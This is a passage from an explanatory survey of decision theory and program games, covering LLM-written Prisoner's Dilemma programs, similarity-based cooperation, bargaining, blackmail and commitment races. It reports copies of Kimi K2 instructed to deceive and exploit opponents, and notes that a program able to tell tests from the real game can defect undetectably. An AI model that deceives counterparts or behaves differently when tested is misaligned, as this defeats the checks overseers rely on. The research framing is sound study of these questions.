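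3. They then trained two extorting networks against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both became more cooperative.

So agents can learn to cooperate by inferring what kind of opponent they face, without seeing its code. But this doesn't require anything like a logical counterfactual. Over 100 rounds, a player's move influences what its opponent does next, so a causal decision theorist can explain why cooperating is worthwhile. The standard method, which doesn't predict the network's own actions, also produced cooperation, so the result probably doesn't depend on agents treating their own choices as evidence about their counterparts.

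### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied program games in which language models write the programs. They first tested whether models can predict a program's behaviour from its code, using 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best of the 2025 models they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84.2% when all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Some weaker models improved greatly when they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. The models did worse on programs that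 make random choices.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds. Each model then saw its opponent's program and the results, and rewrote its own program. This happened ten times in each of ten runs. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

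The programs used their opponent's code most in the first of the ten versions, and much less after that. The models still responded to each other, since a second language model acting as judge classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The models read the opponent's last program while writing their next, but the programs themselves reacted mostly to moves during play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, often ending up as versions of tit for tat. The models told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not do much better than those opponents.

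Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate how a population with the three kinds of instruction would change over time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the plain payoff maximisers took over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the results approximate program equilibria. This is weaker than the usual definition because they compared only three kinds of instruction and did not check whether another program would have earned more.

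These experiments show that language models can predict what a program will do and write a sensible response to it. But in the prediction test, the opponent's moves were fixed, so the model only had to trace the code. In the games, the programs could reward and punish each other over ten rounds, so they had little need to reason about each other's reasoning. Neither experiment required a model to work out what its counterpart would have done if the model's own program had returned something else.

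Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, independently had language models rewrite programs in response to an opponent's code. They tested the method on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where the main difficulty is choosing compatible actions rather than resisting the temptation to defect.

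## Agents that are only partly alike or partly visible

Agents built by different people may reason in much the same way without being copies, and each may have only a rough idea of how the other works. A functional decision theorist must first determine whether two such agents run the same procedure.

The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that any physical fact settles whether two systems run the same procedure. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he describes two calculators that are alike except that the second, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign where the first shows none, and no sign where the first shows one. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the second calculator works out the answer and then negates it, so the two run different procedures. If the sign marks positive numbers there, they run the same procedure in different notation. MacAskill concludes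 that whether the procedures are the same depends on how people choose to read the outputs. A predictor's simulation would then run the agent's procedure on one reading but not on another, and functional decision theory would recommend taking one box on the first reading and two on the second.

The change of labels seems the less serious part of this objection. A functional agent needs to know what its counterpart would do if the agent's own procedure returned something else, and a fixed translation between their outputs is enough for that. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent can also tell from the payoffs which of the counterpart's outputs amounts to cooperating. If the counterpart always did the opposite of what the agent does, its choice would depend on the agent's procedure as completely as a copy's does. The agent should then defect, because it would get 3 instead of the −1 it would get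 by cooperating.

A harder problem is that most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and many mappings may fit the same system. In MacAskill's example, a process in the US economy happens to match the agent's procedure under one such mapping, so the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice. Demski, replying in the comments, agrees that this is one of the main obstacles and says a successful account must not have this consequence. He thinks other questions need such an account anyway, including whether an organism is suffering, if that depends on which computation is running, but this only adds a reason to work on the problem and doesn't solve it.

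MacAskill also points out that most ways of predicting people don't involve running their procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor only needs to know where the agent comes from. On the most natural reading, an agent following functional decision theory treats this as mere correlation and takes both boxes. Levinstein and Soares accept this result in the case of eye colour. Demski thinks the Scottish case could be less clear. Suppose a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that helps to explain how the agent chooses. When the agent imagines choosing differently, it might have to imagine those Scots choosing differently too, though a tenth may be too few to change the prediction.

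*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor that knows nothing about how the agent thinks and consults a reliable appointment book to find out where the agent will be. Levinstein and Soares say that the book's entry still depends on what the agent's procedure returns. This is plausible, since a reliable book would have had a different entry if the agent were going elsewhere. But the book doesn't compute the agent's function, so their verdict relies on a prior judgement about what would have been different.

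MacAskill's last worry is that if a physical process that merely correlates with the agent's choice gradually became more like a predictor, at some point a tiny change would switch the recommendation from two boxes to one. Demski replies that every theory that maximises expected utility switches when one option's value overtakes another's. This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees, but running the same function does not seem to be a matter of degree.

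### Two approximations of one ideal

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* uses this to argue against counting only logical effects. Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, for example by estimating expected utilities from samples or by using rules of thumb when planning is too hard. Suppose two agents try to follow the ideal theory but take different shortcuts. Each does what the ideal theory recommends with some probability, and their errors are independent. In a diagram of logical dependence, arrows run from the ideal theory's output to each agent's output, but no arrow connects the two agents.

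An agent that counts only logical effects holds the ideal and the counterpart fixed when it considers changing its own output. It therefore defects, as a causal theorist would. An agent that conditions on its own output gets evidence about what the ideal recommends, and so about what the counterpart will do. Suppose each agent follows the ideal 95% of the time, and this agent initially considers either recommendation equally likely. The two agents' outputs then match with probability $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$. Conditional on its own output, the agent expects about 1.7 from cooperating and 0.3 from defecting, so it cooperates.

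The post's author compares the first agent to a causal theorist who regards a perfect physical duplicate as literally itself. That theorist could cooperate with its duplicate, but not if one of their rooms were a slightly different colour. Levinstein and Soares don't expect dependence to be so fragile. Their agent cooperates because its twin runs "(a close approximation of) my algorithm", and they say the outputs of a decent approximation should still vary with the original's. This seems right for a predictor who approximates the agent's own program, because there is then an arrow from the agent to the prediction. It is harder to defend when both players approximate something else.

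The agent might reply that the two could happen to use exactly the same approximation. The author agrees this is possible but thinks the probability is far too low, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the link. The post considers three better replies.

A defender could reply that both agents follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and approximate it only in hard ones. The author treats a decision theory as a complete table of situations and actions, so the two agents would have to draw the line between easy and hard in the same place. An agent with more computing power would probably draw it elsewhere. This requirement seems too strict, because two tables can share the entry for this game and differ in others. But one shared entry is not enough for a shared procedure, since CooperateBot's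 table also lists "cooperate" here and nothing the agent does would change it. The defender needs a standard somewhere between one entry and the whole table, which is the theory of similarity that Levinstein and Soares say is missing. The author also doubts that many important situations are easy.

Agents might also converge on an obvious way of approximating, as people who can't communicate may converge on an obvious meeting place. The author answers that this helps the agent that conditions more than it helps the other. Any convergence raises the correlation, but logical effects require identical approximations, and a stronger agent would have to give up accuracy to match a weaker one. This answer holds up fairly well even for agents that share software. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* points out that two agents based on language models are exact copies only if they have the same underlying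 model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt.

The third reply is that agents know their approximations depend on the ideal, even if they don't know what it recommends. An agent could therefore imagine changing the ideal's output, which would change the counterpart's too. If the counterpart follows the ideal with probability $a$ and otherwise does the opposite, cooperating is better when $a$ exceeds two thirds. Two agents that reason like this would both cooperate. But each agent computes only its own approximation, and changing that does not change the ideal's output. As the author says, if there is no real logical effect, the agents are only pretending that there is one, and it is unclear why they don't defect.

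Conditioning has limits too. If two developers start their agents from different basic principles and let them improve separately, the correlation may be too weak for either kind of agent to cooperate. Agents with little computing power may also fail to account for a correlation.

All of this assumes that there is one correct diagram. On a more pragmatic view, people add logical nodes to a causal model because the nodes help them predict the results of their decisions, or of running a program whose details they want to leave out. Agents with different concerns can draw different diagrams of the same two programs, and the history of the software doesn't determine which is right. A modeller could give two close approximations a single node, with some allowance for error. This would restore cooperation, but the theory would no longer explain which correlations matter, because anyone who merges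 two nodes on the grounds that their values usually agree needs a reason not to merge the smoker's choice with the lesion.

### How likely a shared procedure has to be

An agent that is unsure whether its counterpart runs the same procedure can still compare its options. Let $r$ be the probability that it does, and suppose that the counterpart otherwise acts independently. Cooperating then yields $3r-1$ more than defecting in expectation, so it is again the better choice when $r$ exceeds one third. If an independent counterpart would cooperate half the time, this is equivalent to the threshold of two thirds for the probability that the choices match. But independent agents' choices can also match by chance, so a record of matching choices can be a poor guide to $r$. Two unrelated agents that each defect 95% of the time will make the same choice about 90% of the time, even though $r$ is 0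 and neither has a reason to cooperate.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* builds an equilibrium concept on similar reasoning. In a *b*-similarity equilibrium, both players use the same strategy, and neither wants to change it on the assumption that the other will make the same change with probability $b$ and otherwise stay put. Suppose both cooperate with probability $x$ and one considers changing to $x'$. With the payoffs used here, it expects to gain

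$$(3b-1)(x'-x)$$

If $b$ is above one third, any increase in cooperation raises an agent's payoff, so full cooperation is the only equilibrium, while full defection is the only equilibrium if $b$ is below one third. When $b$ is 0, the concept reduces to a symmetric Nash equilibrium. When $b$ is 1, the equilibrium is the strategy that is best if everyone uses it, which is the one Hofstadter's superrational players choose.

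In general, the players' payoff in such an equilibrium falls short of the best shared outcome by at most the range of possible payoffs times $1-b^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of players. If $b$ is 0.9, that factor is 0.1 for two players but about 0.61 for ten, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of players grows.

The same study told nine language models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision in the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated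 most often at 80%, in seven of ten samples, and less often as the score rose further.

Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, which also required an assumption about what it would do otherwise. Most often they assumed that it would defect, which makes cooperating worthwhile above one third with the payoffs used here. In a few cases they assumed that it would do the opposite of what they did, which raises the threshold to two thirds. The test that researchers used to measure similarity made little difference to the models' responses, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. The results therefore show how models react to being told that they are similar, which may have little to do with the true value of $r$.

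### When self-knowledge breaks the link

Conditioning on likeness only works if the agent learns something new about its counterpart from its own choice. The tickle defence uses this point to justify smoking in the Smoking Lesion under evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent following the resulting version of the theory, which they credit to Ellery Eells, also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They say the same of Richard Jeffrey's ratification, another attempt to repair the theory.

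Suppose two agents had the same upbringing, which was equally likely to make both trusting or both wary. Trusting agents cooperate 90% of the time and wary ones 10% of the time, independently of each other. An agent that doesn't know which type it is expects the other to make the same choice as it does with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. Cooperating is then worth 1.46 and defecting 0.54.

Suppose the agent learns by introspection that it is trusting. Its counterpart is then trusting too, and cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does, so cooperating is worth 1.7 and defecting 2.7. If the agent learns that it is wary, the values are −0.7 and 0.3. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, as the causal theorist says. Statisticians would say that knowing the upbringing screens off the agent's choice from its counterpart's. If the counterpart knows its own disposition equally well,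 both agents defect.

The same could happen to two agents that approximate a shared ideal. Their outputs are correlated only because both reflect what the ideal recommends. An agent that became certain of that recommendation would learn nothing more about its counterpart from its own choice, so it would defect. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* explicitly assumes that no screening off occurs. This kind of cooperation could therefore disappear as agents come to understand themselves and their theory better, though it may not be brittle in the way logical effects are.

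The link between two agents' choices is more secure if they are exact copies running on the same input. No fact about their shared character or upbringing breaks it, because both choices follow from the same program. An agent that is still unsure of its output must expect its copy to match it. An updateless agent might also preserve a weaker correlation by choosing its policy as if it had not yet examined itself. That would require deciding which parts of its self-knowledge count as observations, a question that Demski and colleagues left open.

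### A single number, or a blurred view of the program

Similarity can also support cooperation without assuming anything about what an agent's choice implies. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and four co-authors study agents that can't read each other's code but see a single number indicating how similar they are. Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is nearly the same as this one, and otherwise defect". Both cooperate and get 2. If one player switches to DefectBot, the number shows a large difference, so the other program defects and the player who switched gets 0.

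Oesterheld and his co-authors prove that this one number allows the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency. Their experiments also show that agents can learn to cooperate this way with simple machine-learning methods. A program like the one above is a more tolerant CliqueBot, since an added comment need not prevent cooperation. But the number must reflect the differences that matter, because otherwise a program that looked nearly the same but defected would get 3.

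Duclaux and colleagues state this condition exactly in their model of partial transparency. Each program receives a belief about its counterpart, which assigns a probability to each program the counterpart might be. The belief depends on which program the other player actually submitted but may not identify it. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action, the player could substitute a program that takes that action when it receives that belief and looks the same to the counterpart as the original.

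Their theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which each submits a single program lead to exactly the same outcomes as the Nash equilibria of the original game that involve no random choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. The proof is short:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and both cooperate.
2. One player replaces its program with a substitute that defects on the belief it receives and looks the same to the counterpart.
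3. The counterpart receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates.
4. The player now gets 3 instead of 2, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

The argument works for any outcome in which a player could do better by changing only its own action. Conversely, if a pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium, the programs that always take those actions are also in equilibrium.

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't be an equilibrium outcome if even one player can deviate undetectably. That player will defect in any equilibrium, and the other won't cooperate and get −1 when DefectBot guarantees it at least 0. Testing a program on sample inputs doesn't help if the program can distinguish the real game from the tests, because its owner can then change what it does in the real game without changing any test result.

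Most signals are only partly revealing. Duclaux and colleagues studied such signals with their eight-program set and the payoffs used here. They gave each program a caution level, the minimum probability it must assign to counterparts it would cooperate with before it cooperates. DUPOC, for example, now searches for a proof of cooperation for each program its counterpart might be. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof and cooperates if the total reaches its caution level. It can therefore get −1 if its actual counterpart is a program for which it found no proof.

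They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the signal removes, and varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. One kind of signal made programs look alike if they behaved alike, and another if they had similar code. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it.

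Less cautious programs need less information to cooperate. At a caution level of 0.5, full cooperation first appeared at a transparency of 0.14 with behavioural signals and 0.07 with signals based on code. At a caution level of 1, it required full transparency. Populations below the threshold ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling.

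The jump is probably so sudden because there are only eight programs and they follow a cut-off rule. Transparency measures how well a signal identifies a program, not how likely two programs are to be the same, so a transparency of 0.48 can't be used as a value of $r$. The single threshold also depends on the assumption that proofs of a failed search do not fit within the programs' limit. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but there was no longer a threshold above which it always did.

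## How a bargaining partner models such an agent

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, but when two agents divide a gain, many agreements leave both better off than no agreement would. Each extra dollar for one agent is a dollar less for the other. Economists study this conflict with the Ultimatum Game, which two people play once. A proposer offers a responder a whole number of dollars out of $10. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

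Many sales have the same structure. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives the example of a used car worth $5,000 to the only seller in town and $8,000 to the only buyer. Any price in between benefits both. A buyer who won't pay more than $5,300 offers the seller a tenth of the $3,000 gain, like a proposer who offers $1 out of $10.

A causal theorist in the responder's place accepts $1, because accepting leaves it $1 richer than refusing. An evidential theorist accepts too, because it has already seen the offer and its reply gives no further evidence about what the proposer would offer. A proposer who expects either kind of responder offers $1 and keeps $9.

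The result changes if the responder chooses a policy and the proposer bases its offer on a model of that policy. Suppose the proposer is a causal decision theorist that simulates the responder's reply to every possible offer. If the responder's policy is to refuse anything below $9, the proposer gets $1 by offering $9 and nothing by offering less, so it offers $9. The article *Ultimatum Game* explains that a responder would find this policy if it searched for proofs about its own policies, starting with the best payoff.

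If both agents choose policies, neither has an obvious advantage, and nobody has derived a solution from the theories' formulas. If a proposer gave $9 to any responder that had rewritten itself to refuse less, every responder would have a reason to rewrite itself that way. Each side would then gain by fixing its demand before the other did.

### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky suggested an informal solution. Suppose the responder thinks an even split is fair. If it accepted every low offer, a proposer that modelled it accurately would make low offers. If it refused everything below 5, it would get nothing from a proposer who honestly thought that 4.99 was fair. So it accepts any offer of 5 or more, and accepts a lower offer $s$ with a probability just under

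$$\frac{5}{10-s}$$

An offer of 4 therefore succeeds just under five times in six. The proposer keeps 6 when the offer succeeds, so it expects just under 5, which is less than the 5 it would get for certain by offering 5. Arbital raises the fraction to the power 1.01 to get a probability just under it. The table shows the results in dollars.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Average total loss |
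|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 4.99 | 3.33 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 4.98 | 2.14 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 4.98 | 1.24 | 3.78 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 4.97 | 0.55 | 4.48 |

A low offer costs the proposer three cents at most, while the responder bears nearly all of the loss. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes Yudkowsky's reason for keeping the penalty so small, which is that a low offer may be an honest mistake. The responder should therefore make unfair offers unprofitable without trying to destroy everything the proposer hoped to gain.

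Both agents still lose when they honestly disagree about what is fair. If the proposer sincerely thinks it should keep 6, it offers 4 and expects to get about 5, which is 1 less than it considers fair. The responder expects to get 3.33, which is 1.67 less than the 5 it considers fair. In general, if the responder thinks the proposer should keep $g$ and the proposer insists on keeping $k$, they agree with probability about $g/k$ and together lose $10(1-g/k)$ on average. If each thinks it deserves 7, then $g$ is 3 and $k$ is 7, and they lose an average of about 5.71 of the 10.

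Yudkowsky accepted some waste because Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining rule can capture every possible gain and also give agents no incentive to lie about their preferences. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) presented an earlier version of Yudkowsky's idea that did not involve chance. An agent would accept less than its fair share only if the other side also got less than the agent considered fair. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalised this by giving each player a set of outcomes that it regards as fair.

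In the comments on the 2013 post, Armstrong proposed that each side should get the share that the other side considers fair for it. In the disagreement above, the proposer would get 5 and the responder 4, so together they would lose only 1. But if the proposer gets 5 whatever the responder gets, it has no reason to leave the responder 4 rather than nothing. Another commenter called agents "pirates" if they choose the worse result for others when their own payoff is the same, and argued that even a tiny penalty for unfairness would deter them.

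Players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no known last round also have to divide a gain. In a case like one of Arbital's, an agent will cooperate in two rounds out of three if its partner always cooperates, and will defect forever if the partner defects once. With the payoffs used here, the agent gets 7 every three rounds and the partner gets 3. A causal partner accepts these terms, since refusing would leave it with 0. A partner that thinks 6 each is fair could accept with probability just under 6/7 and otherwise always defect. The agent would then expect just under 6 and the partner about 2.57.

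This does not explain why an even split is fair. Arbital suggests the Shapley value, which divides a gain according to what each player contributes. It gives each player 5 here because neither can get anything without the other. Arbital treats this standard as a focal point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too, and doesn't derive it from decision theory.

Suppose the proposer offers 5 and the responder claims that 6 is fair. The responder then accepts only about four times in five, so exaggerating lowers its expected payoff from 5 to 4. It loses out only because the proposer's offer stays at 5. A causal proposer that had modelled the responder would offer 6. Graded refusal therefore deters exaggeration only if proposers also resist unfair demands.

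### Threats

A threat is like a low offer when it is worth making only if the other side is likely to give in. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has a wealthy trading agent's source code and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher can release a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is very cautious and releases the virus only when quite sure the agent will pay.

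Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher foresees that and doesn't release the virus, so the agent loses nothing. Critics say it would be irrational to refuse to pay once the threat had been made.

Choosing a policy does not always prevent blackmail. In a second version, which Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher obtained the agent's original code before the agent could modify itself. A causal agent, even one that chooses policies, assumes that nothing it does now can affect a prediction based on the original code. It therefore won't bind itself to refuse, and might even pay $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse. An agent that treats the prediction and its own choice as outputs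 of the same procedure refuses. The researcher can tell this from the original code, so he does not release the virus.

In both versions, refusal protects the agent only if the researcher models the agent's policy accurately, responds to it, and has not fixed their own behaviour beforehand.

### How accurate the model has to be

Refusing the researcher's demand can be worthwhile even if the predictions are quite poor. Suppose the researcher releases the virus whenever it predicts payment, and predicts correctly with probability $\alpha$ whatever the agent's policy. On average, paying costs $100\alpha$ million dollars and refusing costs $150(1-\alpha)$ million dollars, so refusing is cheaper when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.6.

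To deter low offers, graded refusal requires the proposer to have much better information about the responder than flat refusal does. Suppose a proposer can't distinguish responders that refuse unfair offers from those that accept anything, and let $r$ be the proportion that refuse unfair offers. If they refuse everything below 5, an offer of 1 is worth $9(1-r)$ to the proposer, which is less than 5 when $r$ exceeds 4/9. If they use the graded rule in the table, an offer of 1 is worth about $9(1-r)+4.97r$, which is less than 5 only when $r$ exceeds 99%. A few responders that accept anything are therefore enough to make low offers more profitable than fair ones.

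*Ultimatum Game* uses a similar calculation to suggest why people penalise low offers more heavily than the graded rule would. In experiments, 85% of proposers offer at least $4. Responders almost always accept $5 and refuse smaller offers more often. The article roughly estimates that proposers lose about 80 cents of expected payoff for each dollar they cut from their offer. A harsher penalty makes sense if some people readily accept low offers and proposers can't tell who they are.

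### Whether the partner responds

A responder's willingness to refuse can change an offer only if the proposer could have offered more. *Ultimatum Game* reports that people are far more likely to accept $2 when the experimenters don't allow proposers to offer more. A simple dislike of unequal outcomes would not produce this difference. The article compares these people to agents that know others are reasoning about them. But people can't read each other's code, and they may just be judging whether the proposer meant to be unfair.

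An agent is often unsure whether its partner will respond. Let $c$ be the probability that the partner will offer 5 if it foresees that a low offer won't pay, and suppose that otherwise it offers $s$ whatever the agent's policy. A policy of accepting $s$ yields $s$. A policy of always refusing it yields $5c$, which is better when $c$ exceeds $s/5$. Graded refusal yields about

$$5c+(1-c)\frac{5s}{10-s}$$

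When $c$ exceeds $s/10$, this is better than accepting. If the low offer is 4, graded refusal is better than accepting when $c$ is above 0.4, but always refusing is better only when $c$ is above 0.8. Graded refusal therefore suits an agent that is unsure about its partner, and firmer refusal is more suitable when the partner is unsure about the agent.

A partner may also respond by punishing refusal. Arbital adds a third option to the Prisoner's Dilemma, "nuke", which gives both players −100 if either chooses it. A causal player moves first, and an agent that chooses policies sees that move before making its own. The agent's best policy is to defect if the first player cooperates and nuke otherwise. The first player foresees this and cooperates, getting −1 while the agent gets 3. An agent can therefore make threats for the same reasons that it refuses them.

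Now suppose the first player works out which policy the agent will choose, and nukes unless that policy is to cooperate unconditionally. Every other policy then leads to −100 for the agent, so it surrenders. According to Arbital, a prudent agent should refuse in this case, or refuse often enough that the threat brings no expected gain, but the theory's formula recommends giving in. Finding a general rule under which agents accept beneficial trades but ignore such threats is an open problem.

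### Knowing the partner's prediction

An agent can also do worse because it knows what its partner has predicted. Gary Drescher posed this problem using a Newcomb predictor with less computing power than the agent. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns whether the opaque box is full. It takes both boxes either way, since that adds $1,000. The predictor can't run the agent's program in full, but it can work out that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent unable to compute the prediction might have received $1 million.

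*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. They use PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger than PA and can prove that it is sound. The agent searches for proofs about what its actions yield, starting with the highest payoff. The predictor fills the box if it proves that the agent will take only that box.

| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
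|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All proofs in PA | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first version, PA can trace the agent's limited search step by step. ZFC can prove this and that PA is sound, so it proves that the predictor fills the box exactly when the agent takes one box, and hence that taking one box yields a million dollars. The agent finds this proof without running the predictor's unlimited search.

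In the second version, the predictor's search is limited, so PA can prove how it ends and whether the box is full. PA then proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 if the box is full, or $1,000 if it is empty. The agent takes both in either case, and ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor leaves the box empty. A commenter says one could defend the agent's choice, since PA doesn't prove that the predictor's stronger system is consistent.

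The same thing can happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the counterpart is a weaker predictor that cooperates when it expects the agent to cooperate. If the agent computes the counterpart's move first, it treats that move as fixed and defects. The counterpart expects this and defects too, so both get 0. An updateless agent could avoid the loss by choosing its policy as if it had not computed the move, but only if it counts the results of its own calculations as observations.

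### Partners with fixed demands

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Slepnev in which a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person doesn't know how the agent works, but has heard that it is a powerful predictor, and so writes 9. The agent simulates the person, foresees the 9 and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets less.

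A rock with "9" painted on it would do just as well against this agent. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses almost the same game to argue that, for any agent, one can construct a problem and a rival that does better. If that is right, losing to one rival does not show that an agent is badly designed. A more serious concern is that always giving in may encourage others to make fixed demands.

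Refusing makes no sense if the demand could not have depended on the agent's policy. In an example from *Ultimatum Game*, a farmer should still harvest a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain. A robot that accepts only $9 is different if someone built it expecting proposers to give in. The article advises offering such a robot $9 at most 55% of the time. The robot then gets at most $4.95 on average, less than the $5 it would get by accepting an even split. The proposer expects at most $0.55, instead of the $1 it would get by always giving in.

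If the robot's designer never considered how proposers would respond, this policy costs the proposer at least 45 cents on average and achieves nothing. The proposer has to estimate the probability that the designer would have built a fairer robot if the designer had foreseen resistance. The proposer would get 5 from a fairer robot, so limiting its offers is worthwhile if that probability is above about 10%. It doesn't matter that the designer fixed the robot's behaviour before the game, as long as the designer predicted the proposer's policy first.

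### Bargaining between agents linked only by likeness

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies agents that live in distant parts of a very large universe and can't observe or affect each other. They reason alike but have different goals, and they care about what happens in other parts of the universe. Treutlein assumes they follow evidential decision theory, so an agent that advances the others' goals takes this as evidence that they are advancing its own. They can't make offers or refuse them, so each has to work out alone which compromise the others will choose.

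In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend units on either person's goals. Each unit spent on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. If either of them spends $x$ units on Bob's goals, that adds $\sqrt{2x}$ to his payoff, so the first units each person spends help him most. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. Both can do better if Alice spends a little on Bob's goals and Bob spends some on hers.

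Treutlein proves that, under certain mathematical conditions, agents waste possible gains unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Suppose Alice spends half a unit on Bob's goals and Bob spends 2 units on them. Bob then gets 1 + 2 = 3. If each spent 1.25 units instead, Bob would get about 3.16. Alice would get 12.5 either way. Many weighted sums avoid this waste, but they divide the gains differently.

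One way to choose the weights is to put everyone's utilities on a common scale by adjusting for how much they vary. Treutlein gives an example in which this changes two players' utilities from 0 each to −1 and 3. The first player would be better off without the compromise and so, if rational, would not take part.

Treutlein thinks the Nash bargaining solution is a more plausible focal point. It maximises the product of the players' gains over having no agreement. In the Ultimatum Game, this product is $s(10-s)$, which is largest at an even split. Under this solution, Alice and Bob would each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, giving Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.84. The solution is simple, follows from plausible axioms, and also emerges from models in which players take turns making offers. Treutlein expects similar agents to often find it for the same reasons,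 but presents this as a judgement about psychology rather than a theorem.

The model's equilibrium concept, Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, does not single out this compromise. A dependency equilibrium is a joint belief about everyone's actions in which each player's actions are best for that player, given what those actions imply about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. Treutlein generalises a theorem of Spohn's to show that any compromise better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. Many unequal compromises meet this condition, so the agents still need a focal point.

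The Nash bargaining solution also depends on what would happen without an agreement. This default could be that everyone pursues their own goals, or that each player takes the action that would most improve their bargaining position. The second default can lead to a compromise that is worse for some players than a Nash equilibrium. These agents can't threaten each other explicitly. Treutlein thinks threats might still matter, since each agent is trying to work out what bargaining would have led to, but the question is still open.

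With more than two players, some of them may do better by compromising only with each other, and Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution does not always prevent this. If the players' contributions simply add up, there is always some compromise that no group would want to leave, provided the group expects outsiders to leave no gains unused among themselves and, within that limit, to do what is worst for the group. If the group instead expects outsiders to go back to pursuing their own goals, there may be no such compromise that also leaves everyone at least as well off as in the Nash equilibrium, because cooperation between two players can harm a third.

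The gains also shrink when agents doubt that others with different goals exist. In one of Treutlein's models, there are two sets of goals, and spending on either has the same diminishing, square-root returns. As each agent becomes less confident that others have the other set of goals, it spends less on those goals and expects less help in return. Halving the probability that others have those goals cuts the gains to roughly a quarter. The gains fall more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

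## Racing to commit, and ways to limit the damage

In a demand game like Slepnev's, two players claim shares of $10 and get nothing if the claims total more than that, so a player that foresees a claim of $9 settles for $1. Any player that notices this has a reason to fix its own demand before taking the other's into account. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the commitment race that can result.

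Suppose each player can either commit to claiming $9 or stay flexible. A flexible player claims whatever a committed counterpart leaves, and two flexible players claim $5 each. The table lists the agent's payoff first, in dollars.

| | Counterpart stays flexible | Counterpart commits to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays flexible | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| Agent commits to 9 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

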